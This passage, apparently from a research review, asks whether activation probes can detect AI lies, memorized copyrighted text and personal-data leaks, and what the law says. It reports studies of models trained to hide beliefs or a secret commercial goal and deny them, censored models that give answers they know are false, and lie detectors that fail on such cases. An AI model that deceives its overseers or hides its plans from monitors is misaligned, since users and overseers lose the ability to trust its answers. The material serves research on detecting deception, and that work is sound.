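| The statement is true | It finds the new date on an official website and gives 2 October | Told to mislead voters with a date that is too early, it happens to pick 2 October |
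| The statement is false | It gives 9 October from memory | Told to mislead voters with a date that is too late, it gives 20 October |

Both answers in the bottom row are misinformation. A perfect lie detector would flag the right-hand column, so it would catch the instructed lie about 20 October but miss the sincere error. It would also flag a correct date that the model believed was wrong. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition and acknowledge that what they call a "knowing falsehood" can be objectively true.

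If the chatbots in the NPR story believed their wrong answers about voting, a perfect lie detector would have flagged none of them.

A sincere error might still look different from real knowledge inside the model. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* by giving Llama 3.3 70B false beliefs, one at a time. One was that cakes are normally baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each belief, they trained the model on 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbooks, in which it was true. The trained models used these beliefs in related tasks, like writing code for a smart oven, and mostly kept to them even when told that their training had included something false.

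In tests with linear probes, many of these false beliefs had internal representations similar to those of genuine knowledge. The exceptions were claims that contradict basic facts about the world, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. An old election deadline doesn't contradict such basic facts, and the model learned it through ordinary training, so a lie detector would probably have no signal to detect.

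### What the labels measure

To train or test a lie detector, researchers need examples of lies, but they can't look up what a model believes. Many treat a belief as whatever the model consistently answers when it has no incentive to say something else. Establishing this requires many extra questions, so some probes are trained with labels that take less work to produce.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this method. Two conversations contain the sentence "The world's largest mammal is the blue whale," but the user asks for accurate information in the first and false information in the second. The second is labeled deceptive because of the user's instruction, even though the sentence is true and comes from an existing dataset, not from the model.

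Jayabahu calculates how often such a label agrees with actual lying in a game where a model receives honest and deceptive instructions equally often:

agreement = ½ · [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Here d_honest is how often the model lies despite an honest instruction, and d_deceptive is how often it lies after a deceptive one. If these are 10% and 60%, the agreement is ½ · (0.9 + 0.6), or 75%. A probe could then match its labels perfectly and still be wrong about lying a quarter of the time. In a control experiment, the probes separated the two instructions even when the responses didn't state the value the model might have lied about.

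To test detectors, researchers also train models to lie, which they call model organisms. But a model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the extreme example of a model that is only a huge table of stored responses, which could output a falsehood without any internal process that corresponds to lying.

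Even labels based on a model's answers can be wrong. One widely used test counts an answer to a multiple-choice question about hazardous science as a lie if the model chose the right option in harmless settings and a wrong one in a harmful setting. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check a set of these examples, it disagreed with the answer key for 34% of the supposed lies, so some of them may have been correct answers.

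### Instructed lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues tried to avoid these problems in two sets of tests, published in June 2026. For the first set, they took trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked them again with prompts telling it either to be honest or to lie. The prompts gave various reasons for lying, including pressure and role-play. This set covered 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters.

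They compared four detectors. One was a probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions, a method Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. Another, which they call Did-You-Lie, asked the model whether it had just lied and used the activations at its "yes" or "no". A third asked 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and used the probability the model assigned to each answer. The last was OpenAI's language model GPT-5.5 Pro, which judged the model's written reasoning along with its reply. All four tended to do better on more capable models.

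The second set of tests used 13 model organisms trained from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Each reasons openly about a hidden belief or behaviour but denies it in its reply. For example, one believes the user is a woman. When asked for the French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, it uses feminine word endings, but when asked directly about the user's gender, it says it doesn't know.

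To check that the beliefs were real, the researchers discarded any response in which the model's reasoning didn't clearly show them. They then tested whether the gender beliefs carried over to new tasks that only indirectly involved the user's gender. The organisms built on the newer Qwen model acted on the belief in 78% of cases, compared with 60% for those built on the older one. Some of these tasks can be answered well without revealing the belief, so a model that holds it would not necessarily reach 100%.

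The table shows the median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

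Some of this drop comes from the thresholds. The first probe still scored a lie higher than an honest answer about three times in four, but the threshold the researchers had set using ordinary conversations no longer separated the two.

The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. Cooney and colleagues warn that this is partly an artefact, because the judge was given the model organisms' reasoning, and they had selected model organisms that showed their hidden beliefs there. The judge might do much worse with a model that lies without writing down its plan. The researchers conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but could still be useful alongside other ways of auditing models.

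Cooney and colleagues also corrected an earlier result from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who had reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%. The probe scores an answer by averaging over its tokens, but the released code seems to have set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens. When Cooney and colleagues used averages for the threshold too, the same probe's detection rate on a role-playing dataset fell to 73.2%.

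### Characters who believe false things

A model that plays a flat-earther says false things that its character believes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count these statements as lies if they contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant. They chose this definition because users see the same false content whatever the model's reason for producing it. Their definition of a lie is therefore closer to misinformation than most. But they discarded every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong, so their tests include no sincere errors.

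The dataset contains 8,916 responses from three models, half of them written in the role of one of 15 characters, such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. Most of the earlier probes tested on Llama 3.3 70B separated the characters' answers from the assistant's well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But this test was too easy, because the characters' prompts were enough to identify the false answers.

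In a harder version, the researchers put both answers after the same character's prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.33, so it usually scored the true answer as the lie. The AUROC of a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.86 to 0.44.

One reason may be that the probes were responding to whether the model followed instructions. In another test, the user asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The model answers either "(13)", which is correct but has the wrong brackets, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows the formatting instruction. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the wrong answers in square brackets as more truthful. The exception had an AUROC of 0.96 on this test, but it ranked true and false answers backwards in some other tests.

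This would be a serious fault in a misinformation monitor. A model that writes a leaflet containing false claims because a user asked for one is obeying the user, so a probe like this could rate the leaflet as honest.

von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts, adding questions for which the prompt demands the wrong answer. Because the training data included both obedient false answers and disobedient true ones, obedience no longer helped to predict the label. The new probe's AUROC stayed at or above 0.90 on the characters' answers in all three models, even with identical prompts. It is a linear probe like the others, so the improvement came mainly from the choice of examples. Other misleading cues probably remain, though. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe passed the obedience test and two similar ones almost perfectly, but its AUROC with identical character prompts was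 only 0.17.

### Falsehoods that a model knows are false

The most realistic evidence on misinformation comes from models trained to censor political topics. Casademunt and colleagues (March 2026) studied two Qwen3 models from China, which often make false claims about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The researchers tested the models on 90 questions and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts collected from GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model.

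The censored models occasionally answered correctly, which suggests that they had learned the facts. Training them to answer honestly about unrelated subjects gave better evidence. Over ten answers to each question, the smaller model gave 26% of the facts before this training and 73% after it. The new training data didn't contain these facts, so the model must have learned them earlier.

Casademunt and colleagues then asked the censored models to judge their own answers as if another model had written them. This worked nearly as well as using GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. A probe trained on pairs like the one about the blue whale did about as well as self-judging on the smaller model, but worse on the larger one.

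The labels measure factual accuracy, though. The experiments show that the models know many of the censored facts, but they don't show that a model knew the truth each time it answered falsely, so some of the "lies" may have been mistakes.

Hollinsworth and colleagues reported better results in October 2026. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations. In most of these, the label "falsehood" means that the model contradicts something stated earlier, so an honest misreading of a web page would also count as a knowing falsehood. On the same 90 political questions, their probes, which combine activations from six layers, had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest of the six models they tested.

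However, they used only the clearest cases. A language model rated how deceptive each answer was from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept answers above 90 or below 10, which excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers. Much political misinformation mixes true and false claims or leaves out important facts, and an AUROC of 0.98 on the extremes is weak evidence of how well the probes would handle it.

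Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested seven types of model organism from Cooney and colleagues' study. In the closest comparison, the Hollinsworth probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, against 0.75 for Did-You-Lie. The probe's use of more layers and tokens explains between about half and all of the difference, depending on which single layer the comparison uses. So the poor results in June were at least partly due to the detectors and don't show that trained lies are undetectable.

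An eighth model organism shows that activations can help detect lies that the text alone doesn't reveal. It promotes a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers and denies doing so. With free users it has no such goal, so the same denial is true. The two prompts differ only in a line stating the type of customer, so someone who reads the conversation can't tell which denials are lies without knowing how the model was trained. The probe caught 94% of the false denials at a false positive rate of 2%, and at the same threshold it flagged 2% of the true ones.

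Across all eight organisms, however, the probe caught a median of only 40% of lies at that false positive rate. Asking the model whether it had been truthful and measuring how strongly it favoured "no" worked about as well.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied cases where the lie and the honest answer are the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." The sentence is a lie if the model has shown in other conversations that it knows the answer. The study inserted the same denial each time and compared activations on questions the model could answer with activations on questions nobody could answer. The resulting direction separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.79 on Llama and 0.84 on Mistral. These scores are less impressive than they look, because the best 2.5% of random directions scored at least 0.73 and 0.76 on the same data. The method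 barely beat random directions on Qwen and failed on Gemma.

Directions based on honest and deceptive role-play mostly responded to the wording of a denial. One flagged 88% of false denials and 95% of honest ones. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers in each dataset, none of their six detectors caught at least half of the lies on any model.

Lies of this kind are hard to detect, but the model's activations probably do contain a signal of them. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), most probes had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19 on these lies, far worse than guessing, but a probe trained on part of the same dataset reached about 0.95. Developers can therefore build a much better detector if they know what kind of lie to expect.

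### Whose lie is it?

Lie probes can help when a model says something it has learned is false. They seem most useful for finding censorship or a hidden commercial goal that a developer has trained into a model, because the text of a conversation may not reveal either. If an operator instructs a chatbot to give voters the wrong election date, anyone who can read the instructions can see the problem without a probe.

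Lie detectors help much less when the user is the source of the falsehood. Suppose a user pastes in a post claiming that Americans can vote by text message and asks for a Spanish translation. The model translates it accurately, and the user sends it to thousands of voters. The user may be lying, but the model has only the user's words to go on, as with the agencies that falsely claimed to have a licence.

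A model that translates a false post arguably isn't lying itself. Hollinsworth and colleagues count a response as a knowing falsehood only if it asserts something the model believes is false. A translation asserts at most that the original post makes the claim, which is true. The same goes for correcting the post's grammar or shortening it to fit on a leaflet.

A truth probe might respond to the false claim in the translation, since most large models will have learned that Americans can't vote by text message. But a monitor that blocked the translation would also hinder a journalist who needed it for an article debunking the post.

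## Can activations reveal that a text is memorized, and does that make it infringement?

A model that processes the same song chorus many times during training may store it in its weights, whereas a lie that a user asks it to translate leaves no such trace. If the model's activations then show when it is reciting, a monitor could use them to look for unlicensed copying. Memorization, a model's capacity to reproduce specific training text exactly or nearly so, is therefore a promising target. But a monitor that detected every recited chorus would still have to separate the infringing ones from the rest.

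### What counts as memorized

*FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset for studying memorization, distinguishes reciting a text from knowing its facts and from imitating its style. For example, a model that can write out a song's chorus has memorized a sequence of words, one that can only name the songwriter has memorized a fact, and one that fills new lyrics with the songwriter's favorite phrases has memorized a style. Copyright doesn't cover facts, so recited sequences are the natural target for a monitor.

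To test for them, researchers usually give a model the start of a passage and compare what it writes next with the original. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes a common score:

M = (1/n) · Σ 1(xᵢ = yᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens compared, xᵢ is the model's token at position i, and yᵢ is the original's. Each match counts as 1 and each mismatch as 0, so a model that gets 45 of 50 tokens right scores 0.9. The score works badly for text that is nearly identical. If a model recites ten tokens, adds an extra comma and then recites the next 39, every token after the comma is shifted by one place, and the score falls to about 0.2.

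A match also has to be long enough to rule out coincidence. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper, a computer scientist who studies memorization, was disputing a paper that said models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book, a figure that counted matches as short as five words. On the same measure, one novel scored 19% in a control experiment that the paper described as showing almost no extraction. Cooper accepts the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as genuine.

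Repeating text that the user supplied isn't evidence of memorization. If someone types the first line of a novel and asks a chatbot to repeat it, the chatbot only has to copy the line from the prompt.

A model does not memorize everything in its training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could produce a near-exact copy of the whole first *Harry Potter* book. The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, although Meta had trained the model on that book too. A model can also reproduce a sequence when its training data contains no exact copy of it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that after researchers removed every exact copy of 1,000 memorized sequences from a model's training data, a new model trained on the remaining data could still complete a significant share of them word for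 word. Close variants in that data may explain this.

### One neuron with 99% accuracy

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of memorization in activations, using popular quotations and the openings of well-known books. In *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, Slonski (2024) studied a small model, Pythia 1B, in detail. He collected 100 passages that the model could predict with very high confidence, including speeches, Bible passages, song lyrics and legal texts. For each one, he found a similar passage that the model had not memorized, such as another speech of about the same length. Random text would have been a poor comparison because memorized passages tend to come from certain kinds of source.

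Slonski labelled the tokens by hand, which gave him 10,000 tokens, half of them memorized. He then ranked the model's neurons, each of which supplies one number in an activation, by how well they separated the two groups. His measure was Cohen's d:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD

M₁ and M₂ are a neuron's average values for memorized and other tokens, and SD is the pooled standard deviation, which measures how much the values vary within each group. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold on a neuron with a d of 1 classifies 69% of tokens correctly, and 99% accuracy requires a d of about 4.7. The best neuron in layer 10 reached 99% accuracy. Slonski doesn't mention a separate test set for this figure, so choosing the best of thousands of neurons may have inflated it slightly.

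Slonski also warns against relying on a single neuron, because its value may not reflect how strongly the model has memorized a token, and a feature that isn't specific to memorization may introduce artefacts. He therefore used a neuron from the same layer to label two million tokens from a large text collection, and trained probes on those. The probes were 99.9% accurate, but this mainly means that they agreed with the neuron that supplied the labels. Slonski acknowledges that they could also have learned to recognize the type of text, since the memorized examples came largely from sources such as books, speeches and disclaimers, while the others were random. The better evidence is that accuracy stayed close to 100% on a curated set in which the memorized and non-memorized examples contained the same kinds of text.

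A probe might still detect only the model's confidence about the next word, since Slonski selected his memorized passages for high confidence. He found another neuron that tracks confidence in general. To distinguish memorization from confidence, he tested candidate neurons on repeated text and recalled facts, labelling both as not memorized, since a model can also predict them confidently.

The probes had evidently found something that the model uses when it recites memorized text. When Slonski also suppressed the probes' directions in the model's activations, the model predicted memorized passages no better than unmemorized ones, while its predictions for other text hardly changed. For example, in Martin Luther King's line about children who will "one day live in a nation", the model's top prediction for the last word became "house".

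Slonski examined 1,000 stretches of text that a probe had classified as memorized although the model predicted them poorly. About 79% were memorized text with a few unpredictable words, such as a website's standard description with a new name filled in. Another 18% were disclaimers or phrases like "Click here to", which the model hadn't memorized in the usual sense. A copyright monitor that made these errors would flag text that nobody would sue over.

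### Famous text and memorized text

Famous passages appear in more places than obscure ones, so models memorize them more often. A probe could therefore learn to recognize fame, or the grand style of famous speeches. Slonski tested this by adding an introduction to speeches that the model had not memorized. On a scale from 0 to 100, these are the average memorization scores for the first 20 usable tokens:

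| Text placed before the speech | Layer 5 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| "Here is a very famous speech" | 53.2 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| "Here is a text from a famous book" | 57.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Five memorized speeches | 76.4 | 52.0 | 25.1 |

At layer 5, merely calling a speech famous raised its score a lot. By layer 15, the last in the table, the effect had almost disappeared, except after five memorized speeches, where the score usually fell to zero later in the passage. A developer should therefore prefer a late layer, although the test only shows that a claim of fame has little effect on the probe's score there. It doesn't separate famous speeches from ones the model has memorized.

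Memorization may be hard to separate from fame in natural text. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) counted how often literary sentences occur in two large training collections and found that the most duplicated were famous ones, such as opening lines and verses. All twelve famous lines tested were more common in the same collection, so the researchers couldn't find a famous line that was frequent in only one. They then held fame constant by giving the same lines to models of different sizes. Only the 13-billion-parameter model showed a signal that rose with the number of copies. The test used output probabilities rather than activations, but a probe trained on famous lines would face the same problem.

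Detecting whether a text was in the training data at all has a similar problem. *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs* (2025) uses neuron activations and reports better results than methods based on surface features. However, *Excess Separability* (2026), which also proposes a probe, argues that high scores largely reflect how researchers chose the training and non-training texts. If all the training texts are older than the others, a classifier can tell the two sets apart without using the model. *FiMMIA* (2025) found severe differences between the sets in most of the recent text and image benchmarks it examined.

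*Excess Separability* reports that detecting whether a single text was in the training data is close to impossible when the training and non-training texts being compared are properly matched, though weak signals can add up over a whole collection. Slonski's results are consistent with this because he tested passages that the model could recite, and most training text leaves a much fainter trace. There is also little evidence on activations in particular. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark designed to control for differences between training and non-training texts, compares 15 methods that need no labelled examples, and all of them use the model's output.

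### Reworded text

Text can infringe without matching the original exactly, so a useful probe should also respond when a model changes a few words of the original. Slonski says his method works mainly for verbatim memorization.

He did test memorized speeches that he had rewritten with synonyms. He measured the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over the passage. The original speeches had an average loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% per token. The rewritten ones had a loss of 1.26, or about 28%. Unmemorized speeches rewritten the same way had a loss of 1.7, or about 18%, so the model still predicted the memorized ones somewhat better. But the probe's score for the memorized speeches fell from 98.6 to 4.2 after the rewriting, so it did not detect this remaining difference.

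The test probably understates what a probe can do, because Slonski placed five other rewritten versions before each speech. Those versions activate a separate mechanism for repeating text already in the conversation. When he instead put five exact copies before an unaltered memorized speech, the memorization score fell to 40.8, and a second probe, trained to detect repetition, gave the maximum score of 100. A monitor may therefore give a lower memorization score to a song the user has pasted in, even if the model has memorized it.

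Models can retain a preference for particular wording without being able to recite a text. *Hubble* (2025) trained models on one sentence from each of many pairs of paraphrases. The models began to prefer the version they were trained on with as few as four copies of it in the training data. A probe that only detects fluent recitation would probably miss such a weak preference. This may not matter much for copyright, since slightly preferring one wording is far from reproducing a song.

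*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes a test for whether near-verbatim output was memorized. The test compares a passage with similar passages that were not in the training data, and reports memorization only if the passage scores above a threshold based on those passages. This limits false alarms, but a passage that fails the test may still be in the weights in a form that the prompt didn't elicit. A developer who labeled such passages "not memorized" would train a probe to miss some memorized text.

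### Three tests that disagree

The choice of test can also reverse the verdict on whether a model has memorized something. In *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write random secret codes after a fixed introduction, then trained it further on material that didn't contain them. They used three tests to track what happened to the codes. They call these tests "probes", but none uses activations. One measures the average loss over the first 20 tokens of the answer, another measures it over the secret code only, and the last checks whether the model still writes the code exactly.

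| Secrets and further training | Change in loss, first 20 tokens | Change in loss, code only | Exact recall, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-learned codes, then tasks about screenshots | +0.0001 | +0.0133 | 100%, 88% |
| Well-learned codes, then refusals of harmful requests | +0.0150 | +0.0004 | 100%, 100% |
| Barely learned codes, then tasks about screenshots | −0.0070 | +0.0076 | 0%, 0% |

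In the top row, the model forgot some codes, but the 20-token test missed this because the damage was at the very end of the code, beyond the first 20 tokens. In the middle row, the test suggested forgetting, but the model still knew every code, and 99% of the change was in the fixed introduction. In the bottom row, the test suggested that the model had learned the codes better, but the loss on the codes had risen.

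Fan and colleagues chose these cases after seeing the results, and all come from one model, so they don't show how often such disagreements occur. But an activation monitor that averages over a whole reply could similarly miss two recited lines of a song in a long essay about the singer.

### What US law requires

Even a reliable memorization probe would not measure infringement. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, set out three conditions for infringement in US law:

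- The copied material must be original expression that copyright protects. Facts, ideas, very short phrases and works in the public domain don't qualify.
- There must be copying. The copier needs to have had access to the work, and the result must be substantially similar to the protected parts of it.
- No exception may apply. The most important is fair use, which covers some socially valuable uses such as criticism, research and parody.

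Courts judge similarity by setting aside what copyright doesn't protect and comparing the rest. The less that remains, the closer a copy must be to infringe. A news article that mainly reports facts has "thin" protection, so rewording it is usually lawful, but copying a distinctive paragraph may not be. A novel has "thick" protection, which can extend to its characters and plot even if a writer changes every sentence.

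Courts decide fair use by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. They have no formula for combining these factors. A conversation often shows the amount taken but not the effect on the market.

The test gives a fairly clear result for the two advertising agencies. The chorus is original expression, and the chatbot has reproduced it. If the lyrics were in the training data, the model also had access to them. An advertisement is a commercial use that would be hard to defend as fair, so the agency without permission probably infringes. The other agency has a licence, so it does not. As the earlier calculation showed, no probe can distinguish the two agencies.

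Memorization is most relevant to proving copying, which is one of the requirements for infringement. A long match that is very unlikely to be chance is good evidence that the model had access to the work. A probe's score might support that conclusion, but it doesn't show whether copyright protects the text or whether an exception applies.

### Lawful recitation and unmemorized copying

Two of Slonski's examples show the difference between memorization and infringement. Pythia had memorized both Lincoln's Gettysburg Address, which is in the public domain, and King's "I Have a Dream" speech, which is still under copyright. A memorization probe should correctly give both a high score, but if it were used as a copyright alarm, it would wrongly flag the Gettysburg Address.

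Much of what models recite is harmless. Lemley and Cooper note that models often memorize the standard copyright notice at the front of books because it recurs in nearly the same form. Reproducing it, they add, wouldn't be infringement. A critic who asks for two lines of a song to discuss in a review may have a good claim to fair use.

Haviv and colleagues go further and argue that memorization frequently involves generic, functional or weakly protected material, so tests for it systematically overestimate the risk of infringement. Lemley and Cooper disagree that this is generally true and point to many creative works that models have memorized. The mix of protected and freely usable text matters for a monitor because any memorized passage that is free to use could trigger a false alarm. That mix also depends on the users, since a service for songwriters will handle more protected lyrics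 than one for historians.

Infringement can also happen without memorization. A user might paste in the lyrics of a song released last week and ask the chatbot to lay them out for a commercial songbook. The model can copy the lyrics from the prompt without having memorized them, but the user may still be infringing.

Copying is harder to detect when the model uses new words. Haviv and colleagues cite research in which language models continued a story with its distinctive characters and relationships but without reusing its sentences. They also describe an image generator that produces a recognizable Super Mario in scenes that, as far as they know, were never in its training data. Copyright protects Mario but not the general idea of a video-game plumber. A probe for recited sequences probably wouldn't respond to a story that reuses a character in new sentences, although the model has presumably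 learned a lot about that character.

European law also covers more than literal copying. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) built an automated judge that compares texts on features such as plot, characters, narrative voice and writing style. They found that training models on a set of historical Dutch novels and stories made the models' output more similar to those works on all these features. But there was some similarity even before this training, so a high score does not necessarily mean that a model has copied anything. They add that legal experts still need to check how the scores relate to infringement. Including writing style may be especially contentious, because Haviv and colleagues list artistic styles among the things that US law does not protect.

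### Is the model itself a copy?

Some lawyers and computer scientists argue that a model can infringe copyright even if it writes nothing. In *The Files are in the Computer* (2025), Cooper and James Grimmelmann say that a model has memorized a training text if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of the text can be reconstructed from the model. They argue that such a model is itself a copy of the text under copyright law, because the legal definition of a copy includes any object from which someone can reproduce the work with the help of a machine.

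Haviv and colleagues reply that getting a text out of a model doesn't prove the model contains a copy. A PDF reader opens any PDF file without prior knowledge of its contents, but researchers usually extract a book by prompting the model with passages from that book. Haviv and colleagues compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. The scan holds information about what the person saw, but few people would say the person's brain contains a copy of the picture. They want courts to look at a model's output instead.

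Lemley and Cooper find the comparison misleading. With a brain scan, a separate system produces the picture, whereas a language model generates the text itself. A short prompt can't supply the 300 pages that follow it. They have some sympathy for focusing on output as a policy, but doubt that it reflects current US law. (Lemley, a law professor, has represented defendants in several AI copyright cases, though he had no clients when the article appeared.)

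Lemley and Cooper predict that US courts will treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. On this view, Llama 3.1 70B contains the first *Harry Potter* book but not *Sandman Slim*. Other works fall in between, where a model reproduces the text perhaps once in 1,000 attempts. Even that rate is strong evidence of memorization, because the chance of a match was at most about 1 in 10¹⁶ for comparable books published after a model's training. But Lemley and Cooper think a text that appears so rarely probably isn't a "copy" in the legal sense, even if the model has memorized it.

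European courts have reached opposite conclusions in two cases. In November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, in its case against OpenAI over song lyrics. According to Scharrenberg and Sun's summary, the court held that storing memorized lyrics in a model's weights is an act of reproduction, even if they exist there only as probabilities. It also held that the EU's exception for text and data mining doesn't cover this, and that the company operating the model is responsible, not the user. Lemley and Cooper report that the decision is under appeal.

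The High Court in London decided the other way in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, holding that the company's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The two rulings concern different laws, kinds of model and evidence, so they aren't necessarily inconsistent. According to Lemley and Cooper, no US court had yet ruled on whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorized. Two US district courts had held that training language models on books was fair use, but another had rejected that defence for a company that used a publisher's legal summaries to build a competing research service.

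Whether courts treat a model as an infringing copy will affect how much a monitor can help its provider. If they do, the infringement exists even when the monitor blocks every recited line. But Lemley and Cooper suggest that a court might disregard a copy that users can't practically extract from the deployed system, although this would extend existing law. A monitor that reliably stops recitation could then help the provider's defence. It would help less if the company publishes the model's weights, since anyone who downloads them can run the model without the monitor.

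### What a probe would show

The table compares the legal position of several passages under US law with the likely response of a probe like Slonski's. The legal answers are approximate because courts decide such cases on their particular facts.

| Passage the model writes | Memorized? | Infringing? | Likely probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opening of the Gettysburg Address | Yes | No, it is in the public domain | High |
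| A standard copyright notice | Yes | No, it has too little original expression | High |
| A famous chorus for an agency with a licence | Yes | No | High |
| The same chorus for an agency without one | Yes | Probably | High |
| Two lines of that chorus in a critical review | Yes | Probably not, because of fair use | High, but easy to miss in an average |
| A page of a protected novel with many synonyms | In part | Probably, without permission or an exception | Uncertain, perhaps low |
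| A new story about a protected character | Not as a sequence | Possibly | Low |
| A new song that the user has pasted in | No | Depends on the user's rights and purpose | Low, with a high repetition score |

A provider could reasonably use a high memorization score as a reason to check a passage's copyright status or ask about a licence, but blocking everything above the threshold would also block public-domain text, such as Lincoln's speeches. For pasted text, adding a repetition probe would show that the model is copying from the conversation, but it would give the same result when a songwriter asks for help correcting the spelling in her own lyrics.

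## Can activations identify personal data and its improper disclosure?

A privacy monitor has to recognize personal data, such as a home address or a diagnosis, and judge whether disclosing it is proper. Probes already recognize personal data well in at least one commercial product. Whether disclosure is proper often depends on who receives the data and what the person it describes agreed to, and the conversation may include neither fact.

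### Names, addresses and phone numbers

Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove personal data from the English and Japanese messages that customers send to its AI agents. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), written by staff of both companies, describes the probes that Rakuten adopted for this. Goodfire sells tools for examining the insides of AI models, so it has a commercial interest in good results.

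The probes use activations from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that reads each message alongside the agent. A classifier labels each token as part of a personal name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. To avoid training on customers' data, the team trained the probes on messages written by a language model and tested them on real messages.

Probes on raw activations did poorly when the messages changed from artificial to real. The best probes used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts each activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The nonzero numbers tend to correspond to recognizable concepts.

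The best probe had an F1 score of 96%. The same Llama model scored only 51% when prompted to find the personal data, so its activations held a lot of information that prompting didn't bring out. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1 did about as well as the probe, but cost roughly 10 and 500 times as much.

The team also trained DeBERTa, a smaller text model, for the same task. It found as many items as the best probe when the test required the exact start and end of each item, and more when marking half of an item was enough. A text classifier can therefore do this job without the larger model's activations, as one would expect if the answer is in the text. Goodfire argues that probes are still convenient because an operator who already runs the Llama model can add another detector with almost no extra computation.

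Personal data can be harder to find in a long document. In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) inserted a passage containing personal data into half of a set of long texts that otherwise had none. A probe that averaged the activations of Qwen3.5-9B over the whole text correctly classified 72% of the texts. Two probes that could use individual positions correctly classified all 100 test documents. One was a version of the Gemini probes that use the highest-scoring token, and the other reused a part of the model that drafts upcoming words.

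The perfect scores probably overstate how well these probes detect personal data. The texts without personal data had no inserted passage, so a probe could succeed by picking up on an abrupt change of subject. Inserting a harmless passage into those texts would have ruled this out.

Some probes learn to detect little more than the format of personal data. In *PrivacyScalpel*, Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from reciting email addresses memorized in training. To find the best layer for this, they trained a probe at each layer to separate texts with an email address from texts without one. They labeled the texts with a regular expression, a search pattern that matches strings such as "name@company.com". Their method cut the rate at which the models output these addresses from about 5% to as low as zero. But the regular expression labels a press office's published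 address and a private address the same way, so the probe isn't trained to distinguish them.

Even a perfect detector of personal data types would flag a hospital's ordinary work, and GAVEL's "personal information" element probably would too. If 10,000 messages contain a diagnosis and ten of them go to someone who shouldn't receive them, a perfect detector would flag all 10,000, and only one in a thousand of its alarms would be for a breach.

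### Five parts of a disclosure

Contextual integrity, the theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed, describes each disclosure using five parameters. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, explain them in a critique of how researchers apply the theory to language models. Here they are for the diagnosis:

| Parameter | Ordinary medical work | Probable breach |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | The patient | The patient |
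| Sender | The clinic's assistant | The clinic's assistant |
| Recipient | The doctor treating the patient | The patient's employer |
| Information type | A diagnosis | A diagnosis |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | Without the patient's agreement |

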